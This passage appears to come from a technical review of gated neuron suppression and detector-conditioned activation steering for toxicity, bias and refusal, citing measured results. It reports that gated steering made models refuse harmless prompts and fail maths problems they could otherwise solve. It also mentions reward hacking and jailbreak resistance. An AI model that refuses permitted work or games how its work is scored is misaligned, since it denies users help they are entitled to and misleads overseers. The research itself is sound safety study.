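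The other problem is that a neuron's activation ranges for different topics can overlap. Haider and colleagues measured a great deal of overlap in Llama, although they describe the overlap between topics as limited. On the Emotions data, the overlap was above 75% in 42% of comparisons between two emotions and below 25% in only 4%. Overlap was much lower in BERT, where masking barely reduced accuracy on other topics.

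A range gate fails even when a coordinate's values on two topics overlap fairly little. Suppose the values on each topic are Gaussian with the same spread, and the means are 2.5 standard deviations apart. A random value from the topic with the higher mean exceeds a random value from the other 96% of the time, so the coordinate distinguishes the topics well. But if the first topic's range extends 2.5 standard deviations from its mean, the second topic's mean lies on the edge of that range, and the gate closes on half of the second topic's texts.

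Because every coordinate has its own gate, nearly every text on the second topic loses about half of the masked coordinates if these errors are independent, rather than half the texts losing all of them. A separate detector leaves a harmless text unchanged when it does not trigger, whereas hundreds of gates will almost always change at least one activation. That probably explains why perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by about one point even with range masking.

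*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared full masking with range masking on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Across five datasets, full masking raised perplexity by 10.9 to 23.6, and range masking raised it by 0.7 to 2.3. But on four of the five, the two masks lowered accuracy on the other concepts by amounts within a percentage point of each other. Range masking protected ordinary text but not closely related concepts, which a bias or toxicity gate would most need to protect.

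Range masking did better on grammar. Haider and colleagues tried to stop Llama from predicting one of the verb forms "do", "does", "has" and "have" while preserving its ability to predict the other three. This time they chose coordinates by how much their averages differed between concepts. On average, full masking lowered accuracy by 66 points on the target form and 27 on the others, while range masking lowered accuracy by 70 and 2 points. Each form had only 100 test sentences, but the difference is far too large to be noise. Verb forms may be easier to separate than news topics, or the better selection rule may have helped.

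### From gate to deletion

As the range widens, the gate approaches full masking, because an infinitely wide range contains every value. Haider and colleagues tested 15 widths with GPT-2 on AG-News. The table shows accuracy at four of them.

| Half-width of the range | Target topic (%) | Other topics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3σ | 90.2 | 94.5 |
| 1.5σ | 68.3 | 93.4 |
| 2.4σ | 61.3 | 93.1 |
| 4.5σ | 59.7 | 88.0 |

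Widening the range from 2.4σ to 4.5σ lowered accuracy on the target by less than two points and on the other topics by more than five. In this case, suppressing the neurons outside their usual range for the target mostly hurt performance on topics that were meant to be preserved.

Range masking was sometimes worse than full masking, though. In GPT-2 on AG-News, the average probability of the correct answer on other topics fell by 22 points with range masking and 16 with full masking. For one of the four topics, the falls were 51 and 4 points. Range masking still preserved accuracy on the other topics better overall, but not for that topic. When the researchers moved the masks to layer 10 and used the Emotions data, range masking lowered accuracy on other emotions by an average of 23 points, compared with 14 for full masking.

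Partly closing a set of gates can do more damage than closing them all. Range masking zeroes only some of the values that full masking zeroes, so it should not remove more information. The extra damage more likely comes from the mixture of zeroed and intact coordinates, which could give later parts of the network misleading input, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing.

### Gentler changes inside the range

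Haider and colleagues repeated the DBPedia-14 experiment with two alternatives to setting values to zero, each with and without the range condition. One replaced a coordinate's value with its mean on Wikipedia text. The other dampened the value by a fixed factor, which they give as 0.5 in one place and 0.125 in another.

They also invented adaptive dampening, which suppresses a value most strongly when it is most typical of the target topic. It multiplies a value x inside the range by

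0.5 × |x − μ| / 2.5σ.

In the example, a value of 2.0 on the business coordinate becomes zero. A value of 2.5 is multiplied by 0.25, and a value at the edge of the range is multiplied by 0.5. Values outside the range stay unchanged.

The table gives simple averages over the 14 topics. The first two rows differ slightly from the earlier results because the earlier results excluded the most extreme topics.

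| Change | When applied | Fall on target (points) | Fall on other topics (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Always | 98 | 90 | 5.2 |
| Zeroing | In range | 98 | 66 | 0.9 |
| Mean replacement | Always | 94 | 63 | 7.9 |
| Mean replacement | In range | 94 | 41 | 0.5 |
| Dampening | Always | 71 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Dampening | In range | 70 | 23 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive dampening | In range | 69 | 19 | 0.5 |

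For all three changes tested with and without the range condition, the condition reduced the damage without noticeably weakening the suppression. This is the best evidence so far that making suppression conditional helps in itself, and not only because gated systems tend to make milder changes.

Dampening the coordinates on every text did half as much harm to other topics as zeroing them only when their activations were in range, though it also removed less of the target knowledge. The range condition made more difference to perplexity. A developer who cares most about preserving closely related knowledge might therefore gain more from dampening than from a range gate.

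Adaptive dampening did slightly less harm than fixed dampening applied within a range, with almost the same suppression. The researchers tested adaptive dampening only with ranges, so its results don't show how much the ranges contributed.

Permanent mean replacement raised perplexity more than zeroing did, with a rise of 21 to 23 points on AG-News. Li and Janson found the opposite for whole components of GPT-2. Normalisation may explain the larger rise here. The chosen coordinates are unusually large, so freezing them at their means keeps the hidden state large, and normalisation then shrinks the coordinates that still carry information. Zeroing the large coordinates makes the hidden state smaller, so normalisation enlarges the remaining ones.

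Another option is to move a value only as far as a threshold. *Activation capping* does this along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of coordinates. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a cap to reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. If p is the hidden state's position along the direction and τ is the threshold, the new position is the smaller of p and τ. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a lower limit instead, to keep a model close to its usual assistant persona.

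With a cap of 1.0, a value of 2.3 becomes 1.0, a value of 1.01 changes by only 0.01, and a value of 0.9 doesn't change. The range gate in the example is much more abrupt, because it turns 2.99 into zero and leaves 3.01 unchanged. A cap also reduces extreme values, which a range gate lets through. But it can't distinguish two concepts that both produce values above the threshold.

### Comparing two concepts

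A range gate checks whether a value is typical of the unwanted concept, but not whether it is more typical of another concept. In 2025, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues addressed this with Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), which estimates the probability that a value came from the unwanted concept rather than another. If that probability is 0.8, APP multiplies the value by 0.2. It leaves values outside the usual 2.5σ range unchanged.

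The table compares APP with the two masks and AURA, the permanent dampening method from *Whispering Experts*, on Gemma-2-2B.

| Dataset | Method | Fall on target (points) | Fall on other concepts (points) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | Full masking | 28.4 | 18.7 | 16.9 |
| AG-News | Range masking | 27.6 | 19.4 | 1.0 |
| AG-News | AURA | 15.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| AG-News | APP | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
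| DBPedia | Full masking | 36.4 | 19.4 | 10.9 |
| DBPedia | Range masking | 35.7 | 18.9 | 0.7 |
| DBPedia | AURA | 17.0 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| DBPedia | APP | 12.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

APP was better than range masking in every respect on AG-News. On DBPedia, it did much less damage but removed only about a third as much of the target, and it also removed less on the other three datasets. Weaker suppression may partly explain its small side effects there.

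### How GAPS decides which neurons to change

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, September 2026) applied a similar idea to activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden state. The vector v is the average hidden state on wanted examples minus the average on unwanted ones, such as toxic text. Adding v therefore pushes each coordinate towards its usual value on wanted text instead of zeroing it.

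GAPS applies this push only to coordinates that pass two tests. The first, called the separability gate, is fixed in advance. Like AURA, it uses AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. With n₁ unwanted and n₂ wanted examples, chance alone would make the measured AUROC vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)).

GAPS keeps a coordinate if its AUROC is more than seven of these standard deviations from 0.5. With 700 examples of each kind, the AUROC has to be below 0.39 or above 0.61. Low values count too because the activations of some coordinates fall when the unwanted concept appears.

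The second test, the posterior gate, runs at every token. It uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that a coordinate's current value h came from unwanted text (U) instead of wanted text (W):

P(U | h) = p(h | U) P(U) / [p(h | U) P(U) + p(h | W) P(W)].

Here p(h | U) is the height of the Gaussian curve for unwanted text at h, and P(U) is the probability of unwanted text before looking at h. GAPS sets P(U) and P(W) to one half, so they cancel. It changes the coordinate only if P(U | h) is above one half.

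Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 2.0 on toxic text and 1.2 on harmless text, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on both. Its toxic range is 1.0 to 3.0.

| Current value | P(U \| h) | Range gate | Posterior gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.27 | Changes it | Leaves it |
| 1.8 | 0.73 | Changes it | Changes it |
| 3.5 | Over 0.99 | Leaves it | Changes it |

This coordinate's entry in v is 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8. At a steering strength of 1, the posterior gate would therefore lower a value from 1.8 to 1.0.

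The range gate makes two errors here that the posterior gate avoids. It changes a value that fits harmless text better, and it leaves unchanged a value far more extreme than is usual for toxic text. The importance of the first error depends on the distance between the means. The next table shows how often each gate would act if both distributions were Gaussian with equal spread.

| Distance between means | Range gate, unwanted text | Range gate, wanted text | Posterior gate, unwanted text | Posterior gate, wanted text |
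|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 98.8% | 93.3% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 2.5σ | 98.8% | 50.0% | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| 4σ | 98.8% | 6.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The posterior gate misses more unwanted values but raises far fewer false alarms. When the means are close together, neither gate can work well from a single coordinate. Many coordinates in GAPS may be like this, because its separability gate removes coordinates with no reliable signal but can keep those with a weak one. For toxicity, the researchers used 5,000 examples of each kind, so the separability gate accepts an AUROC just above 0.54. The means of such a coordinate would be only about 0.14 standard deviations apart, and the posterior gate would act on it for about 53% of toxic values and 47% of harmless ones.

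Setting both prior probabilities to one half also makes the gate act too readily if unwanted text is rare. If only 1% of the values came from toxic text, the probability that a value of 1.8 in the example came from toxic text would fall from 0.73 to 0.03. Fereidouni and colleagues acknowledge that developers may want a lower prior for toxic text where most text is harmless.

### Results at a fixed capability budget

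The researchers tested GAPS on Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. They always combined it with CAST or DSAS, two detectors that control how strongly to steer at each token. Each model wrote 10 continuations for each of 500 prompts likely to draw out toxic text, and a classifier judged whether each one was toxic.

They tried a series of steering strengths and reported the lowest toxicity each method reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the average probability of the correct answer on MMLU by more than 3%.

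Without steering, 6.52% of Gemma's continuations and 6.42% of Qwen's were toxic. The table shows the percentage that remained toxic under each condition applied to the coordinates.

| Coordinates changed | Gemma, CAST | Gemma, DSAS | Qwen, CAST | Qwen, DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.56 | 4.06 |
| Those in the toxic range | 4.52 | 3.80 | 2.52 | 2.60 |
| Those that pass the separability gate | 2.78 | 2.06 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
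| Those that pass the posterior gate | 3.06 | 1.26 | 2.16 | 1.86 |
| Those that pass both (GAPS) | 2.14 | 0.48 | 2.12 | 2.32 |

In the best case, GAPS reduced the number of toxic continuations from 176 to 24 out of 5,000, compared with DSAS alone. The posterior gate also beat the range gate in all four columns, and in all four tests of a second task, stopping the models from mentioning concepts such as babies or football. This is probably because every unnecessary change to a harmless value uses up some of the capability budget, so a more selective gate leaves room for stronger steering where it is needed.

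The range gate was worse than placing no condition on the coordinates in both Gemma columns of the table and in three of the four tests on the second task. Haider and colleagues had found a similar problem when they used ranges to limit steering in Llama. The ranges reduced the rise in perplexity from 2.2–5.7 to 0.9–1.8, but for two of the four target news topics they increased the damage to other topics.

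The researchers chose the separability threshold on the same test that produced the 0.48% result, which may have made that result look better than it is. But the least successful of the five thresholds they tried still gave 0.70%, so the choice of threshold can't explain the gap to 3.52%. The two runs also differed in perplexity, which was 16.54 with GAPS and 15.76 with DSAS alone, compared with 16.06 for the unsteered model. DSAS presumably stayed below the perplexity limit because stronger steering would have broken the MMLU limit.

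These results show that checking individual coordinates can improve a system that already has a detector. The researchers never used GAPS without a detector, so the results leave open whether the coordinates could replace it. The researchers also didn't compare GAPS with deleting neurons.

### Would this work on feed-forward neurons?

NeuronLens and GAPS both act on hidden-state coordinates. Each coordinate is a sum of many neurons' contributions, and such sums tend to be Gaussian, which may explain the bell-shaped distributions. A single feed-forward neuron's activation, by contrast, is often near zero on most tokens and large on a few.

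A range gate could fail badly on such a neuron. Suppose that on toxic text, its activation is 0 on 90% of tokens and 5 on the other 10%. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1.5, so its range runs from −3.25 to 4.25. The gate would have no effect, because the activations inside the range are already zero and the activations of 5 fall outside it. A simple cap would work better, as would a posterior gate based on the real distribution instead of a Gaussian.

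Gating may also have less advantage over deletion in this case, because deleting a neuron changes nothing on tokens where its activation is already zero. A gate can prevent damage only on harmless text where the neuron is active. If the gate relies on the neuron's activation alone, it can do this only when the activations on that text differ from those on toxic text.

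## Does a separate detector help, and how accurate must it be?

A separate detector can combine thousands of coordinates, so it can pick out a pattern that no single neuron shows clearly. GAPS used such detectors to set the strength of its steering. Nearly all the evidence about these detectors comes from activation steering rather than silencing neurons. In these experiments, good detectors let researchers remove more toxicity for the same loss of capability, but bad ones sometimes did more harm than having no detector.

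### One decision per prompt

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called CAST in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. CAST uses a behaviour vector v, which pushes the model towards refusing a request, and a condition vector c, which represents a type of prompt, such as harmful prompts. To find c, the researchers recorded hidden states on 4,050 harmful and 4,050 harmless prompts and took the direction along which the states varied most.

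CAST projects the hidden state h onto c and measures the cosine similarity s between h and that projection. It is 0 if h is perpendicular to c and 1 if h lies along it. The rule is

h' = h + αv if s > θ, and h' = h otherwise,

where α is the steering strength and θ the threshold. In some layers harmful prompts have the lower similarity, and the rule then uses s < θ. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, CAST steered when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. The researchers chose the layer, threshold and direction of the inequality with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

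They then tested the models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows the refusal rates for three of the models.

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, original | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Steering without a condition made the models refuse harmless prompts too. With CAST, refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 2.2 percentage points in these models. But the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same dataset, which makes false alarms less likely than in real use.

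Once CAST triggers, it adds the behaviour vector at every later step of the reply. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), CAST's official software checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. It would therefore miss a biased reply to a prompt that looked harmless.

### One decision per token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, made the decision at every token and every steered layer. Their method, DSAS, uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden state or another internal vector t and outputs a number between 0 and 1:

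h(t) = σ(w · t + b),

where σ is the sigmoid function and training sets w and b. Here h is the gate's value, not the hidden state. If T(t) is the steered version of the vector, DSAS uses the blend

(1 − h(t)) × t + h(t) × T(t).

A probe output of 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and an output of 1 applies the full change. If T adds 2v, an output of 0.05 adds 0.1v and an output of 0.9 adds 1.8v.

The researchers trained each probe on only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They had no labels for individual tokens, so they averaged the vectors over each sentence and reduced the averages to five dimensions to limit overfitting. The gate slows generation only slightly. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote one reply at a time on an A100 chip, its speed fell from 26.9 to 24.9 tokens per second, and part of that slowdown came from the steering itself.

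The same blend could gate neurons. If T sets a neuron's activation a to zero, the result is (1 − h)a, so the mask entry is 1 − h. False alarms could do more damage here than in steering, because silencing a neuron erases whatever information it carried, while adding the same vector to every hidden state preserves the differences between them. The DSAS experiments tested only steering.

### Capping the error and protecting harmless directions

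MERA, from Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, uses a linear probe that predicts how wrong the model's answer will be. If the predicted error w · h is above a limit α, MERA makes the smallest change to h that brings it down to α:

h' = h + ((α − w · h) / |w|²) × w.

This is a cap, like activation capping, along the direction that predicts errors. The researchers try several limits on held-out questions and keep the best one only if it improves accuracy by more than

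√(ln(2K/δ) / (2N)),

where K is the number of limits tried, N the number of questions and δ the accepted risk of being fooled by chance. With K = 10, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the improvement must exceed 6.2 percentage points. If no limit passes, MERA doesn't steer at all.

Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on six models and five tasks, reading the answers in two ways. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 60 combinations, stayed the same in 34 and fell very slightly in two. That is a good safety record, but only for the task used for calibration, and the researchers acknowledge that MERA could harm other abilities. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) points out that MERA mainly suits tasks with labelled answers and doesn't directly address open-ended writing.

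*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) has no explicit threshold. It multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix Δ, scales the result by a strength λ, and adds it to h, so h' = h + λΔh. Training makes Δh close to zero on harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r on harmful ones.

Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, harmless prompts produce (1, 0) and (2, 0), and harmful prompts produce (1, 1). A matrix that multiplies r by the second coordinate adds nothing to the harmless states and adds r to the harmful ones. But if a new kind of harmless prompt produces (1, 0.5), the matrix adds half of r to that state. The hidden states of real harmless prompts vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so the researchers treat the directions with the least variation as unused.

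In Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer raised the share of jailbreak attacks the model resisted from 48% to 92%. The model's average score on four tests of ordinary usefulness went from 67.1 to 67.3. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt stopped all the attacks but lowered the average to 29.1.

### What the detectors gained

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared the methods on prompts designed to draw out toxic text. For each method, they reported the lowest toxicity it reached within limits on capability loss like those for GAPS: perplexity could rise by at most 5% and MMLU could fall by at most 3%. The table shows the percentage of output that was toxic. Its two constant methods are CAA, which adds a fixed vector, and LinEAS, which learns how to rescale and shift each coordinate.

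| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA, constant | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS, constant | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 60.0 on MMLU with constant CAA and 59.8 with DSAS, compared with 60.8 for the original model. The scores are almost equal because every method had the same budget. As with GAPS, a more selective gate therefore lowers toxicity further instead of preserving more knowledge.

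Having a detector wasn't enough to beat constant steering. Constant LinEAS did better than CAST, MERA and AlphaSteer in the smallest model, and constant CAA did better than all three in Gemma. In Gemma, CAST's condition was so strict that it rarely triggered, which protected the model's abilities but left most of the toxicity. The small training set may have hurt AlphaSteer's results, since its matrix has far more parameters to learn than a probe does.

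A second experiment comes closer to comparing the methods at equal suppression. It used a fixed strength of 1 for constant steering and 2 for steering with DSAS, and applied both at several places in the network. Each pair in the table lists constant steering first and DSAS second. ITI also adds a fixed vector, taken from a classifier.

| Method and place, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
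|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, attention output | 12.1 / 11.2 | 14.3 / 13.9 | 59.5 / 60.4 |
| CAA, hidden state after the feed-forward block | 6.6 / 6.4 | 17.2 / 14.4 | 55.6 / 59.7 |
| ITI, hidden state after the feed-forward block | 8.7 / 8.3 | 17.6 / 14.6 | 53.6 / 59.3 |

At nearly the same toxicity, constant CAA on the hidden state lowered MMLU by 5.2 points, while CAA gated by DSAS lowered it by 1.2. This is some of the clearest evidence that a separate detector can preserve knowledge. But when the researchers applied CAA to the feed-forward block's output before the model added it to the hidden state, perplexity rose above 100 and MMLU fell below 25%, with or without the gate.

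They also tested whether the gain came from detection by adding random noise to the probe's training data until the probe learned nothing useful and gave outputs around 0.5. DSAS then behaved like constant steering at half strength, and its trade-off between toxicity and capability returned to that of constant CAA. This suggests that the detector's information mattered, and not only the gentler steering. Nadeem and colleagues' study lacks a similar control, in which the gate acts at the wrong times.

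### What a wrong decision costs

Let d be the average damage from suppression on an input where the unwanted behaviour is absent. Deletion does this damage on every such input, while a gate with a false-alarm rate of f does f × d on average.

Misses add a cost that deletion avoids. Let p be the share of inputs that show the behaviour, q the share of those that the detector misses, and c the harm from each miss. The average cost per input is then

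deletion: (1 − p) × d

gate: (1 − p) × f × d + p × q × c.

The formulas assume that deletion always stops the behaviour, and that a closed gate suppresses the same neurons just as strongly.

Take 100,000 prompts, of which 1% show the behaviour, and a detector with 5% false alarms and 10% misses.

| Outcome | Deletion | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Needless suppressions | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Warranted suppressions | 1,000 | 900 |
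| Misses | 0 | 100 |

The gate avoids 95% of the needless damage, even though 85% of its alarms are false. Deletion does less total harm only if a miss is more than about 940 times as harmful as a needless suppression. That could easily be true if a miss helps someone build a weapon and a needless suppression makes an answer slightly worse. It is less likely if a miss produces a mildly biased sentence and a needless suppression blocks a medical question.

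A balanced test set can make such a detector look better than it will be in use. Its F1 score is 0.92 when half the test prompts show the behaviour, but only 0.26 on the 100,000 prompts above, because harmless prompts are so much more common there. A developer who chooses the threshold on balanced data, as Lee and colleagues did, may get a detector that triggers too readily in use.

The accuracy that a gate needs also depends on the best permanent alternative. If a mild permanent edit achieves the same suppression with average damage e on harmless inputs, the gate preserves more only when f × d is below e, or

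f < e / d.

Suppose the permanent edit lowers accuracy by half a point, and the gated change lowers it by ten points whenever the gate closes. Gating then preserves more accuracy only if the detector's false-alarm rate is below 5%. If the permanent edit lowers accuracy by only a twentieth of a point, the limit is 0.5%. A gate's usual advantage is that it allows stronger suppression, but stronger suppression needs a more accurate detector.

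### Errors at every token

A detector that checks each token has many more chances to be wrong. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless tokens and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 200-token reply is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87.

The damage depends on how long the gate stays closed. A gate that reopens at the next token suppresses the neurons on 1% of tokens, while one that stays closed for the rest of the reply suppresses them on 57% on average. To limit false alarms to 5% of replies in the second case, the detector could make only one error in about 3,900 harmless tokens.

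Real errors cluster in certain replies. A history of a massacre contains many violent words, so a toxicity detector might trigger repeatedly on that reply and never on a recipe. With the same error rate per token, fewer replies would be affected than if errors were independent, but those replies would be damaged more. Requiring several alarms in a row would filter out isolated errors but slow detection.

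### Calibrated is not the same as accurate

DSAS uses the probe's output directly as the strength of the intervention, so the probe's calibration matters. If a probe is calibrated, about 80% of the texts that receive an output of 0.8 are toxic, and likewise for other values. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues checked this on 600 new comments from the dataset that supplied the training sentences. The average gap between the probes' outputs and the actual frequencies of toxic comments was small, between 2.5 and 4.9 percentage points.

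The probes still classified only 76% to 80% of the comments correctly. Half of the comments were toxic, so a probe that always output 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on this test without distinguishing toxic comments from non-toxic ones.

A calibrated gate can also do a lot of needless steering. Suppose a probe outputs only 0.24 or 0.76 and is right 76% of the time on both kinds of comment. Its average output on harmless comments is 0.76 × 0.24 + 0.24 × 0.76, or about 0.36, so the gate would steer them at more than a third of full strength on average. It should steer Wikipedia text less, and its values on that text were low in the published examples.

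As with the prior probability in GAPS, calibration on half-toxic data doesn't carry over to real text, where toxicity is rare. If only 1% of real texts are toxic, correcting for this would turn an output of 0.99 into 0.5 and an output of 0.5 into 0.01, making the gate much more selective. The researchers argue that DSAS needs only to rank tokens correctly, because a developer can adjust the overall strength. But that adjustment can't change the ratio of steering on toxic text to steering on harmless text, and that ratio determines how much knowledge the gate preserves.

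A developer can instead tune the shape of the gate. *Dr. No* (2026) describes a gate for models that answer questions about images, where steering every input can make the model decline questions it could have answered. The gate has a threshold, which the formula printed by Nadeem and colleagues lacks, and a temperature, which controls how sharply the gate switches. The researchers set both using data. *Dr. No* also allows a minimum gate value above zero, which keeps some steering on every input. This reduces misses but causes more needless changes.

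Token-level detection is harder to check. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested their probes on comments in which people had marked the toxic words. Within toxic comments, a marked token got a higher gate value than an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time, where chance is 50%. The gate therefore locates toxic words only roughly, and it also steers some of the neutral words around them.

### False alarms on unfamiliar text

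The false-alarm rate in a lab test may not apply to other harmless text. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a test from harmful requests that particular models had answered. For each request, they generated harmful variants and ten harmless neighbours, five that kept the request's structure and five that reused its alarming words. They measured how often steered models refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones. The table also gives the change in MMLU, in percentage points.

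| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused (%) | Harmless answered (%) | MMLU | Mistral 7B: harmful refused (%) | Harmless answered (%) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 97.1 | – | 32.2 | 99.2 | – |
| Constant steering | 88.4 | 47.8 | −6.2 | 89.9 | 63.2 | −21.6 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | −0.1 | 67.5 | 91.4 | −1.2 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | −2.5 | 73.2 | 95.8 | −10.3 |

With CAST, Llama's MMLU score barely changed, but the model refused more than a quarter of the harmless neighbouring prompts. A developer who checked only MMLU would have thought the gate did almost no damage. A classifier labelled the refusals and agreed with people on 92.6% of a sample, so labelling errors can't explain such a large drop in answered prompts.

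AlphaSteer failed in the opposite way on Mistral. The model still answered nearly all the harmless prompts close to the unwanted behaviour but lost more than ten points on MMLU. AlphaSteer is trained to keep its changes small on familiar harmless prompts, but this evidently did not protect every kind of question. A detector therefore needs testing on harmless text both close to the unwanted behaviour and far from it.

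The worst false alarms occurred on mathematics. Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on three models that solved between 79% and 96% of the word problems in GSM8K without steering. With CAST, the models solved none of these problems and none in a harder set. Sheng and colleagues think the detector mistook maths questions for malicious prompts.

Adding AlphaSteer's refusal vector to every prompt left Llama-3.1-8B with a GSM8K score of 65%, while CAST reduced it to zero. This shows that a gated change can be worse than a permanent one when the gate closes wrongly and the change is too strong. It doesn't contradict the cost formulas, which assume equally strong suppression, because the two methods used different vectors and settings. Canesse and colleagues ran CAST on the same model with almost no loss on MMLU, which includes mathematics, so the zero on GSM8K may be due more to a particular threshold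 than to a flaw in every version of CAST.

This risk remains despite MERA's statistical guarantee, which assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Users can change what they ask at any time. A developer could log a random sample of prompts, have people label them, and recalculate the false-alarm rate for each type of use.

### Detecting the behaviour too late

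An accurate detector can still act too late. In *Steering When Necessary*, Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect when Llama-2-7B-Chat was departing from a truthful answer. Their measure on TruthfulQA was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers.

| When the system steers | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 66.5 |
| Always, at a fixed strength | 76.1 |
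| If the probe detects a problem after the question | 72.6 |
| After the probe detects a problem in the reply | 62.1 |
| After detection, with the last ten tokens rewritten | 80.6 |

Steering only the rest of the reply after a probe detected a problem was worse than not steering at all, because the model had already started a false answer and every later token depended on it. Deleting the last ten tokens and regenerating them with steering worked much better. Constant steering also worked better than steering that began late, so a gate can do worse than a permanent change even when its probe has found a real problem.

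A neuron gate would face the same difficulty, because closing it can't change the words the model has already produced. Backtracking would help, but a chatbot would have to withhold the latest tokens from the user until the detector had checked them. Ten tokens may also be too few for a model that reasons at length. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a finding by Zur and colleagues (2025) that steering fails once a model has committed to a line of reasoning.

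Deciding from the prompt alone whether to intervene avoids the delay, but the prompt may not contain enough information. On the same TruthfulQA test, CAST scored 58.3%, below the unsteered model. Cheng and colleagues explain that a harmful request can often be recognised from the question alone, but a false answer usually can't. Bias probably falls in between, since some questions openly invite a stereotype and others lead to one only after several turns.

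### Behaviour that comes back

In a conversation, the unwanted behaviour can also return after the gate has reopened. Nadeem and colleagues designed their memory score to address this problem. The main tests of CAST, DSAS, MERA and AlphaSteer used single prompts, so they don't measure how often a gate would have to close again.

The closest evidence concerns recovery within one reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) added vectors that pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic. The model sometimes stopped partway through, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the original question while the steering was still active. They found 26 internal features linked to this recovery, and ablating them reduced self-correction by 25%.

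In that experiment, the recovery helped because the steering was making the answer worse. The same tendency could work against a gate that suppresses bias, if the model corrects the suppression like an error and returns to its earlier wording. A detector that checks only the prompt would miss this. One that keeps checking could respond by suppressing more strongly, but it would risk a false alarm at every token. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to run long conversations in which the provocation stops after a few turns, and record how often the bias returns and how long the gate stays closed once it is no longer needed.

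## Does choosing neurons for each input beat fixed pruning?

Engineers who compress language models face a choice similar to the one between gating and deletion, though they aren't trying to remove an unwanted behaviour. To make a model cheaper to run, they switch off a share of its neurons or weights, called the sparsity. Fixed pruning switches off the same ones for every input. Input-dependent pruning leaves the model itself unchanged and, as *TopK-Guided* (2026) explains, can choose a new pattern for each token. Comparing the two methods at the same sparsity provides an independent test of whether choosing what to switch off for each input preserves more knowledge.

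### Contextual sparsity

Input-dependent pruning relies on contextual sparsity: for any one text, a small part of the network gives nearly the same output as the whole. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on OPT, a family of older Meta models, by running each text through a model twice. The first run recorded which neurons and attention heads contributed most, and the second used only those. The results stayed similar with up to 95% of the feed-forward neurons and 80% of the attention heads switched off, but the parts needed differed from text to text.

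Choosing neurons for each input is easy in OPT because it uses ReLU, which sets most of its neurons to exactly zero. Newer models rarely produce exact zeros, so pruning them nearly always degrades them somewhat.

Deja Vu uses small trained predictors because running the whole model first would save no time. Each one uses the hidden state from slightly before a block to predict which of the block's neurons will matter. This works because the hidden state changes slowly from layer to layer.

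Dong, Chen and Chi (2024), in *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation*, did without a trained predictor. Their method, GRIFFIN, runs the full model on the prompt, scores each neuron, and uses only the top scorers to write the reply. The score of neuron i is

s_i = √(Σ_t (a_ti / |a_t|)²),

where a_ti is the neuron's activation on prompt token t and |a_t| is the length of the list of all the layer's activations on that token.

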